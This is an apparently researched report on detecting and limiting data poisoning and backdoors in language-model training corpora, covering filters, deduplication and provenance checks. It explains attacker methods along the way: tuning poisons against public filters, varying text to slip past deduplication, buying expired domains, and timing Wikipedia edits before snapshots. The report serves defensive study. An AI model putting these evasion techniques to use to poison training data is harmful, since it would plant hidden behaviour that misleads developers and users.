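Losing 0.1% of a corpus matters very little. The developers of Dolma 3 discarded more than 96% of their crawled web documents through filtering and deduplication before they selected the training mix. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their classifier gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of pretraining, which uses higher-quality text, they chose a threshold of about 0.01 and removed 5%.

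It is therefore better to use an imprecise filter to discard documents than to raise an alarm. But if nobody reads the discarded documents, the developer never learns that there was an attack. The filter also doesn't remove clean documents at random, so even if it removes a small percentage of clean documents overall, it can remove a large share of those from one source, dialect or subject.

### How many more poisons the attacker needs

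An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more documents. If the filter catches each poison with probability s, a share 1 − s gets through. To have m poisons in the training data on average, the attacker must supply

m / (1 − s).

A filter with sensitivity s multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must supply by 1/(1 − s). For 250 to survive, the attacker must supply 2,500 at 90% sensitivity, 25,000 at 99%, and 250,000 at 99.9%. Graf and colleagues use the same arithmetic for web comments, where an attacker who wants n poisoned pages in a corpus must try n/p pages if each has a probability p of getting in.

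Hu and colleagues write that filters would need "near-perfect recall" to stop their attack on agents. The recall a filter needs depends on how many documents the attacker can plant, which is why 90% is plenty in the example with fewer poisons. To reduce K poisons to m, a filter needs a recall of 1 − m/K. Reducing 250 to 100 takes only 60%. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used about 500,000 poisons. Reducing those to 2,500 takes 99.5%, and one version of the backdoor still occasionally worked at that number.

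Planting more documents also makes the attack easier to discover. If an attacker plants 25,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, a filter with 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would discard 24,750 of them, along with about a million clean ones. The poisoned documents would make up 2.4% of the discards, so someone who read about 125 discarded documents at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer who discards documents automatically should therefore still read a sample of what the filter removed.

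### When the filter misses the same kind of document every time

The factor 1/(1 − s) applies only if each poisoned document has an independent chance of getting past the filter. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument for filtering, because an attacker with a copy of the filter can test documents privately and plant only those that pass. The filter's sensitivity to the planted documents is then zero, however high it was in tests. The attacker may have to write ten drafts for every one that passes, but writing a draft is much easier than getting a document into the corpus.

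Many filters that developers use on web text are public. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three tools built by opponents of AI through public filters. One of the tools, Poison Fountain, serves text and program code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

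Another of the tools traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of its output passed the filters at first, but a trivial change in formatting raised this to 91.9%. The filters judged the form of a document and didn't check whether its content was correct. They were built to remove junk, so the result is only weak evidence about dedicated poison detectors. But it shows how much someone can gain by testing small changes against a filter they can run themselves.

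Keeping a filter secret makes this kind of testing harder, though an attacker can still practise on a similar public one. As with human readers, a second filter helps only if it catches poisoned documents that the first one misses. Two filters that each catch 90% of poisoned documents would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if both missed the same documents.

An average sensitivity of 90% can also mean that a filter catches every poison from nine kinds of attack and none from the tenth. An attacker who uses the tenth kind loses no documents to the filter, so they don't need to plant extra ones.

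### Outlier detection on captioned images

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that a full scan can work at a fairly low poison rate. The researchers studied models that learn to match pictures with captions, the kind Carlini and Terzis had attacked. Their dataset had 2.3 million image-caption pairs, of which about 230 (0.01%) contained a small patch as a trigger.

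The method first trains a model on the suspect data and uses it to map each picture to a point, so that pictures the model treats as similar lie close together. The poisoned pictures all share the trigger, so they form a tight group far from everything else. The method then samples random batches of about 2,000 pictures. A batch seldom contains more than one poisoned picture, so a poisoned picture usually appears far from its nearest neighbours.

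The best version of the method wrongly flagged 0.25% of clean pairs while catching 95% of the poisons. The scan took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips, after roughly 100 chip-hours of training. If the time grows in proportion to the data, scanning a billion pairs would take about 440 chip-hours, excluding training.

The method did worse on a clean-label attack, in which the attacker added the patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target. It had to flag 11% of the clean pairs to catch 95% of those poisons, even though the poison rate was seven times higher.

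Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs that looked most isolated and trained a new model on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while the model's accuracy on a standard test fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Removing 1% was enough for this attack. Two of the other attacks still succeeded 9.6% and 15.0% of the time after 10% was removed.

The scan also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in the original dataset, all with the same caption. Nobody is known to have planted them. The researchers reconstructed a visual pattern from a model trained on the data. When they added it to other pictures, the model matched 92% of them to the cake caption. A developer would probably want to remove such a pattern, but finding it isn't evidence of an attack.

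### TraceGuard

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for features that an attacker can't easily remove. They reasoned that a small set of poisons must push the model in a common direction to have any effect, and that this should leave patterns across the dataset even if each poison looks normal. Their filter checks, for example, whether similar pictures have similar captions and whether unusual phrases recur. It ranks the examples in several ways, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and automatically sets the number to remove.

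Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. Thirteen of these attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the remaining data.

Attacks sometimes succeeded even when the filter caught most of the poisons, evidently because the few it missed were enough. In one test, the filter removed 91% of the poisons, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run of the same attack, removing only the poisons the filter had detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing every poison reduced it to under 2%.

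Li and colleagues also ran the filter on unpoisoned datasets. It removed 5% to 10% of each of three single-source datasets and 20% of a mixture of four sources, including about 6% of the examples from one source and 41% from another. This is a serious weakness for a web corpus, which mixes a very large number of sources. The filter also can't be used to tell whether a dataset is poisoned, because it removes a good deal of data either way.

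The filter performed poorly at low poison rates. In the main comparison, it caught every poison from one attack. But when the researchers varied how common those poisons were, it caught none at the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, while still removing 10% of the data.

Attackers who knew how the filter worked had mixed success. For one attack, rewording the captions reduced the filter's sensitivity from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from under 2% to 16%. For two others, rewording didn't help. Altering the pictures and captions together hid one of these almost completely, but also reduced its success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. Evading detection can therefore make an attack much less effective, though it evidently doesn't always.

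A detector that works well in one test may also do poorly in another. Li and colleagues ran Huang and colleagues' detector on the same 19 attacks, and it caught an average of 7.4% of the poisoned pairs. On a patch attack like the one it had detected almost perfectly in the earlier test, it caught 4.8%, no better than flagging pairs at random. The new test used about 100,000 pairs instead of 2.3 million, which may explain some of the difference.

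TraceGuard's largest dataset had about 590,000 examples and took between three and four hours to process. If processing time grows in proportion to dataset size, a billion examples would take seven to nine months on the same hardware.

### A test on fine-tuning data

The evidence on text is less encouraging. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attack that makes a fine-tuned model reveal questions from other people's training examples. They mixed 100 poisoned examples, which look like ordinary exchanges about mathematics, with 5,040 clean ones. They then tried three programs for detecting unusual text, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. They also asked a language model to judge every example.

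They scored each filter by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. The best filter reached 0.378. It caught 39% of the poisons, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language model scored 0.024 and caught about 4% of the poisons. Five of the ten settings caught no poisons.

Discarding every document the best filter flagged would leave about 61 poisoned documents. In a separate experiment, 50 poisoned documents more than tripled the share of training questions that one model revealed almost word for word, so the attack would probably still work.

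### From these tests to a web corpus

All these poison rates are far above 250 in a billion. Huang and colleagues' rate of 0.01% is 400 times higher. Li and colleagues used 0.6% when they tested several attacks at once (24,000 times higher), and Furukawa and Oprea's rate was about 2% (nearly 80,000 times higher). The table shows how many clean documents each filter would flag for every poisoned one it caught, if its error rates stayed the same on a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones.

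| Filter | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged per poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection, patch attack | 95% | 0.25% | 10,500 |
| TraceGuard, average of 19 attacks | 98.4% | 5.4% | 220,000 |
| Best filter in the fine-tuning test | 39% | 1.3% | 136,000 |

The error rates would probably change. Outlier detection may work better when poisons are rarer, because each is less likely to have another nearby, but it works only if the model has learned to group them. TraceGuard looks for patterns that recur across a dataset, and a few hundred poisons in a billion documents leave a much fainter pattern. It also gets much of its evidence by comparing a picture with its caption, and an ordinary web document has no such pair.

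## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

An attack needs many documents that teach the model the same thing, so those documents must have something in common. Deduplication, which most developers already do, compares documents with each other, so it can remove a group of poisoned documents even if no reader would recognise any one of them as poisoned. It reliably removes copies of a single text, but leaves most documents that share only a phrase or an idea.

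### Why developers deduplicate

Developers adopted deduplication for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a web corpus of 360 million documents. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Removing repeated text cut this copying by about 90%. It also made training more efficient and reduced the overlap between training and test data.

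Many of the near-copies were automatically generated pages that differed only in a few details, such as flight adverts for different cities. Others were news articles that several sites had published.

### Exact matching

The simplest method computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. But a single changed character produces a different hash, so two copies of an article with different page footers both stay.

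Finding a passage that recurs inside otherwise different documents takes more work. Lee and colleagues joined the corpus into one string and sorted every position alphabetically by the text that follows it. This sorted list, called a suffix array, puts identical passages next to each other, so one pass through it finds them all. They used it to remove repeated passages of 50 tokens or more.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

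MinHash is the usual method for finding documents that are similar but not identical. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a version that works as follows:

1. Split each document into shingles, which here are all the runs of five consecutive words. A page of 1,000 words has 996 of them.

2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of shingles that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. This is their Jaccard similarity. If two copies of a 1,000-word page differ by one word in the middle, they share 991 of 1,001 shingles, so their similarity is 0.99.

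3. Give each document a short signature, because comparing the full text of every pair would take too long. A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the signature records the smallest number in the document. Doing this with 112 different hash functions gives a signature of 112 numbers.

4. Divide the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents match if they agree on all 8 numbers in at least one band.

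5. Group the matching documents and keep one from each group at random. Two documents can be in the same group without matching each other, if both match a third.

The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. Each shingle that occurs in either document is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents' smallest numbers match only if that shingle occurs in both.

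For two documents with similarity s, all r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r. The chance that none of b bands agrees is (1 − s^r)^b, so the documents match with probability

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The table compares FineWeb's setting with the one that Lee and colleagues used.

| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% | almost 0% |
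| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The second setting separates similar from dissimilar documents more sharply, but it needs 9,000 numbers per document instead of 112. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes this as too much computation and reports a similar curve with 1,395. Checking each pair again can avoid false matches with less computation. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 14 bands of 8, but then keeps only matches with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8.

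All of these settings are meant to find documents that are mostly the same. A threshold low enough to catch documents with a similarity of 0.3 would also merge many ordinary pages that share a template or a long quotation.

### Three groups of 250 poisons

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 copies of one text. If the copies are identical, exact matching across the whole corpus leaves one. If they are on different sites with different headers and footers, MinHash will still match nearly all of the copies it compares. Dolma 3's developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus, so it didn't compare copies in different parts, and about 32 near-copies would remain if the poisons were spread at random.

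FineWeb's developers deduplicated each of their 96 crawls separately, which could leave up to 96 copies of a document. They did this because removing near-copies across all the crawls had cut up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and hardly improved the resulting models. In one old crawl, the text that remained was worse than the text they had removed.

Either way, fewer than 100 copies would remain, and the gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. The comparison is only rough, because those documents were all different. Still, deduplication is probably a good defence against an attacker who plants the same page many times.

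Now suppose that the 250 poisons are 1,000-word pages that share a 500-word passage but otherwise differ. Any two pages share only 496 of their 1,496 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.33. FineWeb's setting would match such a pair about 0.2% of the time. About 64 of the 31,125 possible pairs would match on average, but these matches tend to involve the same few pages, so MinHash would remove only about ten of the 250.

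If the shared passage had only 40 words, the similarity would be below 0.02 and MinHash would almost never match two of the pages. The documents that Souly and colleagues used have even less in common. Their openings and gibberish differ, and they share only a short trigger, so the usual deduplication methods would probably not remove them.

Removing repeated passages works better when the passage is long. Dolma 3's developers removed repeats of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words of English. They processed 57 parts of the corpus separately and kept at least one occurrence in each part, so a 500-word passage shared by 250 poisons would remain in about 56 of them. A 40-word passage would be too short to be removed. FineWeb's developers also tried removing repeated lines, but this removed 78% of their tokens and made their models worse, so they didn't use it.

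If the poisoned documents all make the same claim in different words, their shingles barely overlap, so exact matching, passage matching and MinHash would all leave them in the corpus. Grouping them requires a method that compares meanings.

### Deduplication by meaning

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) proposed the usual method. A trained model converts each document into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that documents with similar content have similar embeddings. Software sorts the embeddings into thousands of clusters and measures the similarity of every pair within each cluster. Where documents are more similar than a chosen threshold, it keeps one and removes the rest.

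Deduplication takes much less computation than training. For 440 million images, it took about 110 chip-hours, less than 1% of the time needed to train a model on them. NVIDIA now offers the method in its data-processing software. The software compares documents only within the same cluster, so it may miss the similarity between poisoned documents that discuss the same claim in very different contexts.

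The choice of threshold matters more. With a strict threshold, Abbas and colleagues found that their method removed mostly templated text from C4, in which only a name or place had changed. With a looser one, it also removed different adverts for Nike shoes, many of which shared no template. Poisons that promote one product in varied language are more like the shoe adverts, so catching them would require the looser threshold.

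That setting removes a lot of clean data. In the C4 experiments, removing 20% of the documents gave about the same model quality as an ordinary near-duplicate filter that removed 4%. In Dolma 3's final mix, 20% would be about 770 million documents. The share can be much higher in a more specialised collection. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that MinHash and semantic deduplication together removed about 80% of a set of FineWeb pages about manufacturing.

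Much of this text is redundant, so losing it may do little harm to the model overall. The damage could be worse on the subject the attacker chose. A threshold loose enough to merge 250 planted opinions about Citroën would probably also merge many honest reviews of its cars, leaving the model with less genuine evidence about them.

Semantic deduplication also compares whole documents. If a planted comment is a small part of a long page about something else, the embedding will mostly reflect the page's main subject, so the method will probably not group that page with others that carry the comment.

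### Evidence from poisoning experiments

Few experiments have tested deduplication against poisons directly. Graf and colleagues added a document-level deduplication filter to their simulation of planted web comments, and it did not affect how many comments survived. The formula predicts this result because the comments were short and the surrounding pages differed. But the result is weak evidence about other attacks, and a filter finds fewer duplicates in a sample of pages than in a full corpus. The researchers also didn't test whether a model trained on deduplicated pages would still learn the attacker's preference.

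Experiments with code models provide some indirect evidence. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) describes attacks that fine-tune a model to suggest insecure code. The original poisons were slightly altered copies of a few files, and the researchers acknowledge that removing near-duplicates would stop these attacks. So they repeated six successful attacks on a 350-million-parameter model, using poisons with almost no near-duplicates. Four still worked, with the insecure code appearing in 46% to 64% of the model's suggestions. The other two became much weaker.

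These poisons made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker could expect in a web corpus. The researchers also suspect that the attacks may have weakened because the new files contained unusual combinations of functions, rather than because the duplicates were gone. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) accepts that a near-duplicate filter could catch its poisons and argues that small variations would defeat the filter, but doesn't report a test.

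Research on memorisation helps to explain why poisons don't need to be exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted a 100-token passage ten times into each of 100 books and fine-tuned a model on them. They then used the model's predictions to distinguish the inserted passages from similar ones it had never seen. A score of 0.5 would mean guessing and 1 would mean perfect separation:

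| What the book contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens changed in each variant | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens changed in each variant | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

The model evidently learned from the text the versions shared. Memorising a passage differs from learning a backdoor, but the result suggests an attacker loses little by varying the text slightly. A developer who removes only exact copies may therefore leave much of an attack's effect in place.

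### Repeated strings as a clue

An auditor can also use deduplication methods to detect poisons instead of removing them, by looking for rare strings that appear in many documents from unrelated sources and reading those groups of documents first. This works even if nobody knows the trigger, because a suffix array can count every repeated string in a corpus.

An auditor who reads related documents together can notice patterns that no single document shows. There is also much less to read than in a random sample. Suppose a billion documents contain 100,000 suspicious groups, one of which consists of the 250 poisons. At five minutes per group, 50 people could check every group in about a month, while reading a large enough random sample would take them two years. The 100,000 is only an illustration, and the true number could be far higher.

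Ordinary text contains many repeated strings. Software licences appear at the top of countless program files, and unrelated sites use the same cookie notice. People quote scripture, speeches and song lyrics, and shops copy the manufacturer's description of a product. Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million pairs of near-duplicates in C4. They also found 280 groups with more than 5,000 members, the largest of which had 250,933, so a group of 250 would not stand out by its size.

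Removing near-duplicate documents can still leave many copies of the same passage in a corpus. *The mosaic memory of large language models* examines SlimPajama, whose developers had already removed such documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies in which about a tenth of the tokens differed.

The number of unrelated sites on which a string appears is probably a better guide than the number of copies. A website's menu may appear a million times, but only on that site. An auditor can set aside known licences and famous quotations automatically. Comment spam is harder to rule out, because spammers also post the same text on many unrelated sites. Removing the spam would do no harm, but reviewing it could take much of the auditor's time.

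The length of the string also matters. A search for repeated passages of 50 tokens would miss a backdoor whose poisoned documents share only a short trigger. Counting shorter strings would include the trigger, but also surnames, product codes, error messages and usernames, many of which appear in a few hundred documents. The auditor would then need another test, such as checking whether the text after the string is always abnormal. Counting strings won't find poisoned documents that share only a meaning.

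### Keeping the records

Developers who deduplicate a corpus already find many groups of copied documents, but they often delete the copies without keeping a record of them. When deduplication reduces 250 identical poisoned documents to one, the attack will probably fail, but the evidence of it also disappears. The remaining document looks like any other page, so an auditor who reads it can't tell that it once appeared on 250 sites.

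Records would also help with attacks that deduplication only partly removes. An auditor who found one poisoned document could look up its group of duplicates, see where the deleted copies came from and search those sites for more. They could also check whether the developer had kept an altered copy and deleted the original. This can easily happen because FineWeb's software keeps a random copy and Dolma 3's keeps the most recent one.

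*Olmo 3* describes a high number of copies of a page as a weak sign of good quality, and acknowledges that deduplication discards this information. But a developer who used the count to favour popular pages would also favour a poison that an attacker had copied many times. It would be safer to check why a page was copied before counting it as popular.

Storing the records would take little space. Each would hold three eight-byte numbers, for the document, its group and its site, so records for the 38.7 billion web documents that Dolma 3's developers deduplicated would take up about 930 gigabytes. The text left after deduplication takes up about 40 times as much.

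Some developers already keep such information. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that RedPajama v2, another open web corpus, labels duplicates instead of removing them, so users can decide what to remove. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video dataset that semantic deduplication cut by about 30%. Its developers reused the embeddings and clusters to build a search engine for the whole training set, which they use to find problems in the data.

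## What provenance adds

Provenance is the record of where a document came from, when someone collected it and whether it has changed since. It can help an auditor even when the text gives nothing away, because a poison that reads normally may still come from an unusual place or have appeared at an unusual time. A record can establish three separate things:

- **Integrity:** the document in the training data is the one that the developer or dataset maintainer originally collected.
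- **Origin:** who wrote the document, or at least who could have written it.
- **History:** when the text first appeared and when it changed.

None of these shows that a document is harmless, because someone who publishes poisoned pages on their own website and leaves them there for five years will have a perfect record on all three.

### Content that changes after listing

Many datasets of captioned images are only lists of web addresses and captions. Distributing the images would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them from the original sites. The user may therefore get something different from what the maintainers saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

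The gap exists partly because domain names expire, and anyone who then buys them controls what they serve. In the ten datasets that the researchers checked in 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest share in the oldest dataset. LAION-400M lists about 400 million images, and controlling 0.01% of them, or about 40,000, would have cost no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M, a similar list. This was already possible for COYO-700M on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers spent collecting it.

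Far fewer than 40,000 images are enough for some attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) for each of ten targets without changing the captions. For six of the ten, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label. The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They logged the requests without serving any pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

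### Hashes and their cost

Hashes prevent split-view poisoning. The maintainer publishes the hash of each image at the time of collection, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers.

Websites often change their images harmlessly, for example by resizing or compressing them. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would therefore discard 62% of the available images. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to users preferring accurate models to secure ones. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

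Corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma 3 avoid this problem because their developers distribute the text itself. Users can check the files against a hash to confirm that nobody has altered them since release. But the hash will still match if a page was already poisoned when the crawler visited it.

### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and instead publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. The timing is predictable, so someone could make a malicious edit shortly before the software copies a page, and the edit would stay in the snapshot after editors had removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

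They estimated from records of past edits and reversions, without editing any articles themselves, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Among the other languages they studied, the median was about 8% and the highest was 25.3%. Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these percentages, but a few hundred articles would be a tiny fraction of the number they represent.

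The researchers propose two defences:

1. **Random order.** If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure of including it. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or nearly 90%, of articles.

2. **Delay.** Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot as a five-minute one.

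Both defences fail if nobody notices the edit. An attacker could target articles that few people watch or a language with few moderators, or write something that looks correct. The remaining 10% also matters because an attacker can make up for the losses with more edits, as with an imperfect filter.

### Official guidance

The fullest government advice on this subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends hashes, randomised or delayed snapshots, and a signed, append-only record of every change to a dataset. Investigators could use such a record to trace poisoned data to its source.

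This is good advice for data that has a trusted original, but a web crawl has no earlier version to compare with and no editor looking for malicious changes. A legitimate update can also change a page completely. The guidance acknowledges these problems and calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". For crawled data it instead recommends consensus, which means accepting something only if it appears on many different sites.

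Consensus makes some sense for the guidance's example of a picture with its caption. It would work badly for a text corpus, because a developer would have to discard the large share of useful pages that appear on only one site. It would also favour poison that an attacker had copied widely.

NSA and its partners also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned documents, so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results, which came out later the same year, make it doubtful that this works against simple backdoors. Another recommendation is to ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier could honestly certify this without ever having looked for any.

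More recent guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies, updated in March 2026, is clearer about the limits of hashes and signatures. These can confirm that data matches what its source published, but they can't detect changes made before publication. The agencies say methods for tracking every change since a dataset's creation are still in development. Even a complete record of changes to a web page wouldn't show whether its original text was poisoned.

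### Strangers' text on trusted sites

A domain name shows who runs a site, but much of the text on it may come from other people. Newspapers publish readers' comments, and shops publish customers' reviews. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's comment could get into a training corpus this way. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for comment sections and combined the results with their filter tests. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

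| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus.

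That number could be too high or too low. Most of the 190,000 attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so someone who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to try over 800,000 pages, if comments there survived at the same rate. Some sites also block automated posting in ways a saved copy of the page doesn't show. The researchers posted only on their own test sites, so they couldn't measure this.

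Even 250 comments may not be enough to create a backdoor, since they are about thirty times shorter than the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival, probably because the filters judge the whole page and a comment is usually a small part of it. Small changes can help much more when the attacker's text is the whole document, as the tests of public filters on anti-AI tools showed.

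### Why adverts don't get in

Advertisers also put text on sites they don't own, but their adverts don't seem to get into crawled corpora. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text adverts. Advertising networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the code.

They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots filled, but 76% of them held separate frames whose contents don't appear in the page's own text. Another 5.6% did contain text, but it was all automatic topic links or stray code, and advertisers had written none of it. The study left out sponsored articles and other adverts that the site's owner approves, but an auditor has little reason to suspect a page just because it carries automated adverts.

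### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this does to poisons, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
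| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived rewriting in 70.0% of cases, but without the trigger the model no longer learns when to give them. An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish poisons that had already passed the filters for 250 to survive rewriting. Rewriting therefore looks like a good defence against the kind of backdoor for which there is the strongest evidence that a small, fixed number of poisons is enough. It does much less against opinions in ordinary prose, which are also the poisons a reader is least likely to recognise.

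### How far planted comments shift a model

To measure how far their models had shifted towards the favoured company, Graf and colleagues tested how often each one gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50%. These are the averages over three pairs of companies for the smallest and largest models:

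| Model | No poison | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, after pretraining | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The poison clearly affected the pretrained models, but fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, especially in the larger ones. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest less than 15%. The poisoned text was formatted as exchanges between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels to make the text look more like an ordinary comment, the largest model shifted just as much in pretraining but showed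 no effect after fine-tuning. Planted opinions are therefore a much less certain danger to a finished chatbot than to a pretrained model.

In these results, the amount of poison also predicts the shift in a model's opinions much better than the poisoning rate does, although model size may also matter. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate a larger model received more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on between 260,000 and 280,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, their scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

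The 0.001% of tokens that moved the largest model by 11 points comes to about 10,000 comments. If the effect depends on the absolute amount of poisoned text, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place that many. If it depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, an attacker targeting a corpus the size of Dolma 3's final mix would need to place about 1.2 million comments, which would take nearly 900 million attempts.

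### Using origin in practice

Since a trusted domain can carry anyone's text, recording which parts of a page a stranger could have written is more useful to a developer than recording the domain alone. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, then either dropping them or filtering them more strictly. Dropping them all would be simple, but it would remove a lot of useful discussion. On a forum, it would remove the main content. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account.

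Stricter default settings in WordPress could also protect many of the easiest targets, since about 85% of the pages with comment sections used it.

### What a document's history can reveal

To check whether anyone had already carried out a split-view attack, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different images since the dataset's release.

Image changes alone were a very weak clue to poisoning. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its images had changed, and 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Checking for changes in both images and ownership worked far better. In the smaller dataset from 2018, only one domain with more than ten images had a new owner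 and visibly different pictures. The new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advert.

This check would miss an attacker who had owned the domain from the start, or who had posted comments on someone else's site. For comments, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and flagging pages with new user text. Common Crawl's archive goes back years, so the copies often exist. But busy forums gain new text every day, and a page that first appears in the latest crawl has no earlier copy to compare.

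An old date is more useful, because a comment that a crawler saved in 2012 is very unlikely to be an attempt to poison a modern language model. The date has to come from the crawler, because a site's owner can print any date on a page. Deduplication destroys this evidence if it keeps only the most recent copy, so the records of deleted copies should include the earliest date.

### Reading suspect sources more heavily

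An auditor can use documents' origin and history to decide which ones to read. Pages that accept comments without an account make up about 0.8% of a crawl, if the proportions that Graf and colleagues found hold generally. Suppose an auditor suspects a similar group that makes up 1% of a billion-document corpus, and the group contains 90% of the corpus's 250 poisoned documents. Then 225 of the group's 10 million documents are poisoned, or one in 44,000. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor has to read about 133,000 documents from the group. That is slightly more than the 120,000 needed if the group held all 250, and far below the 12 million needed for the corpus as a whole.

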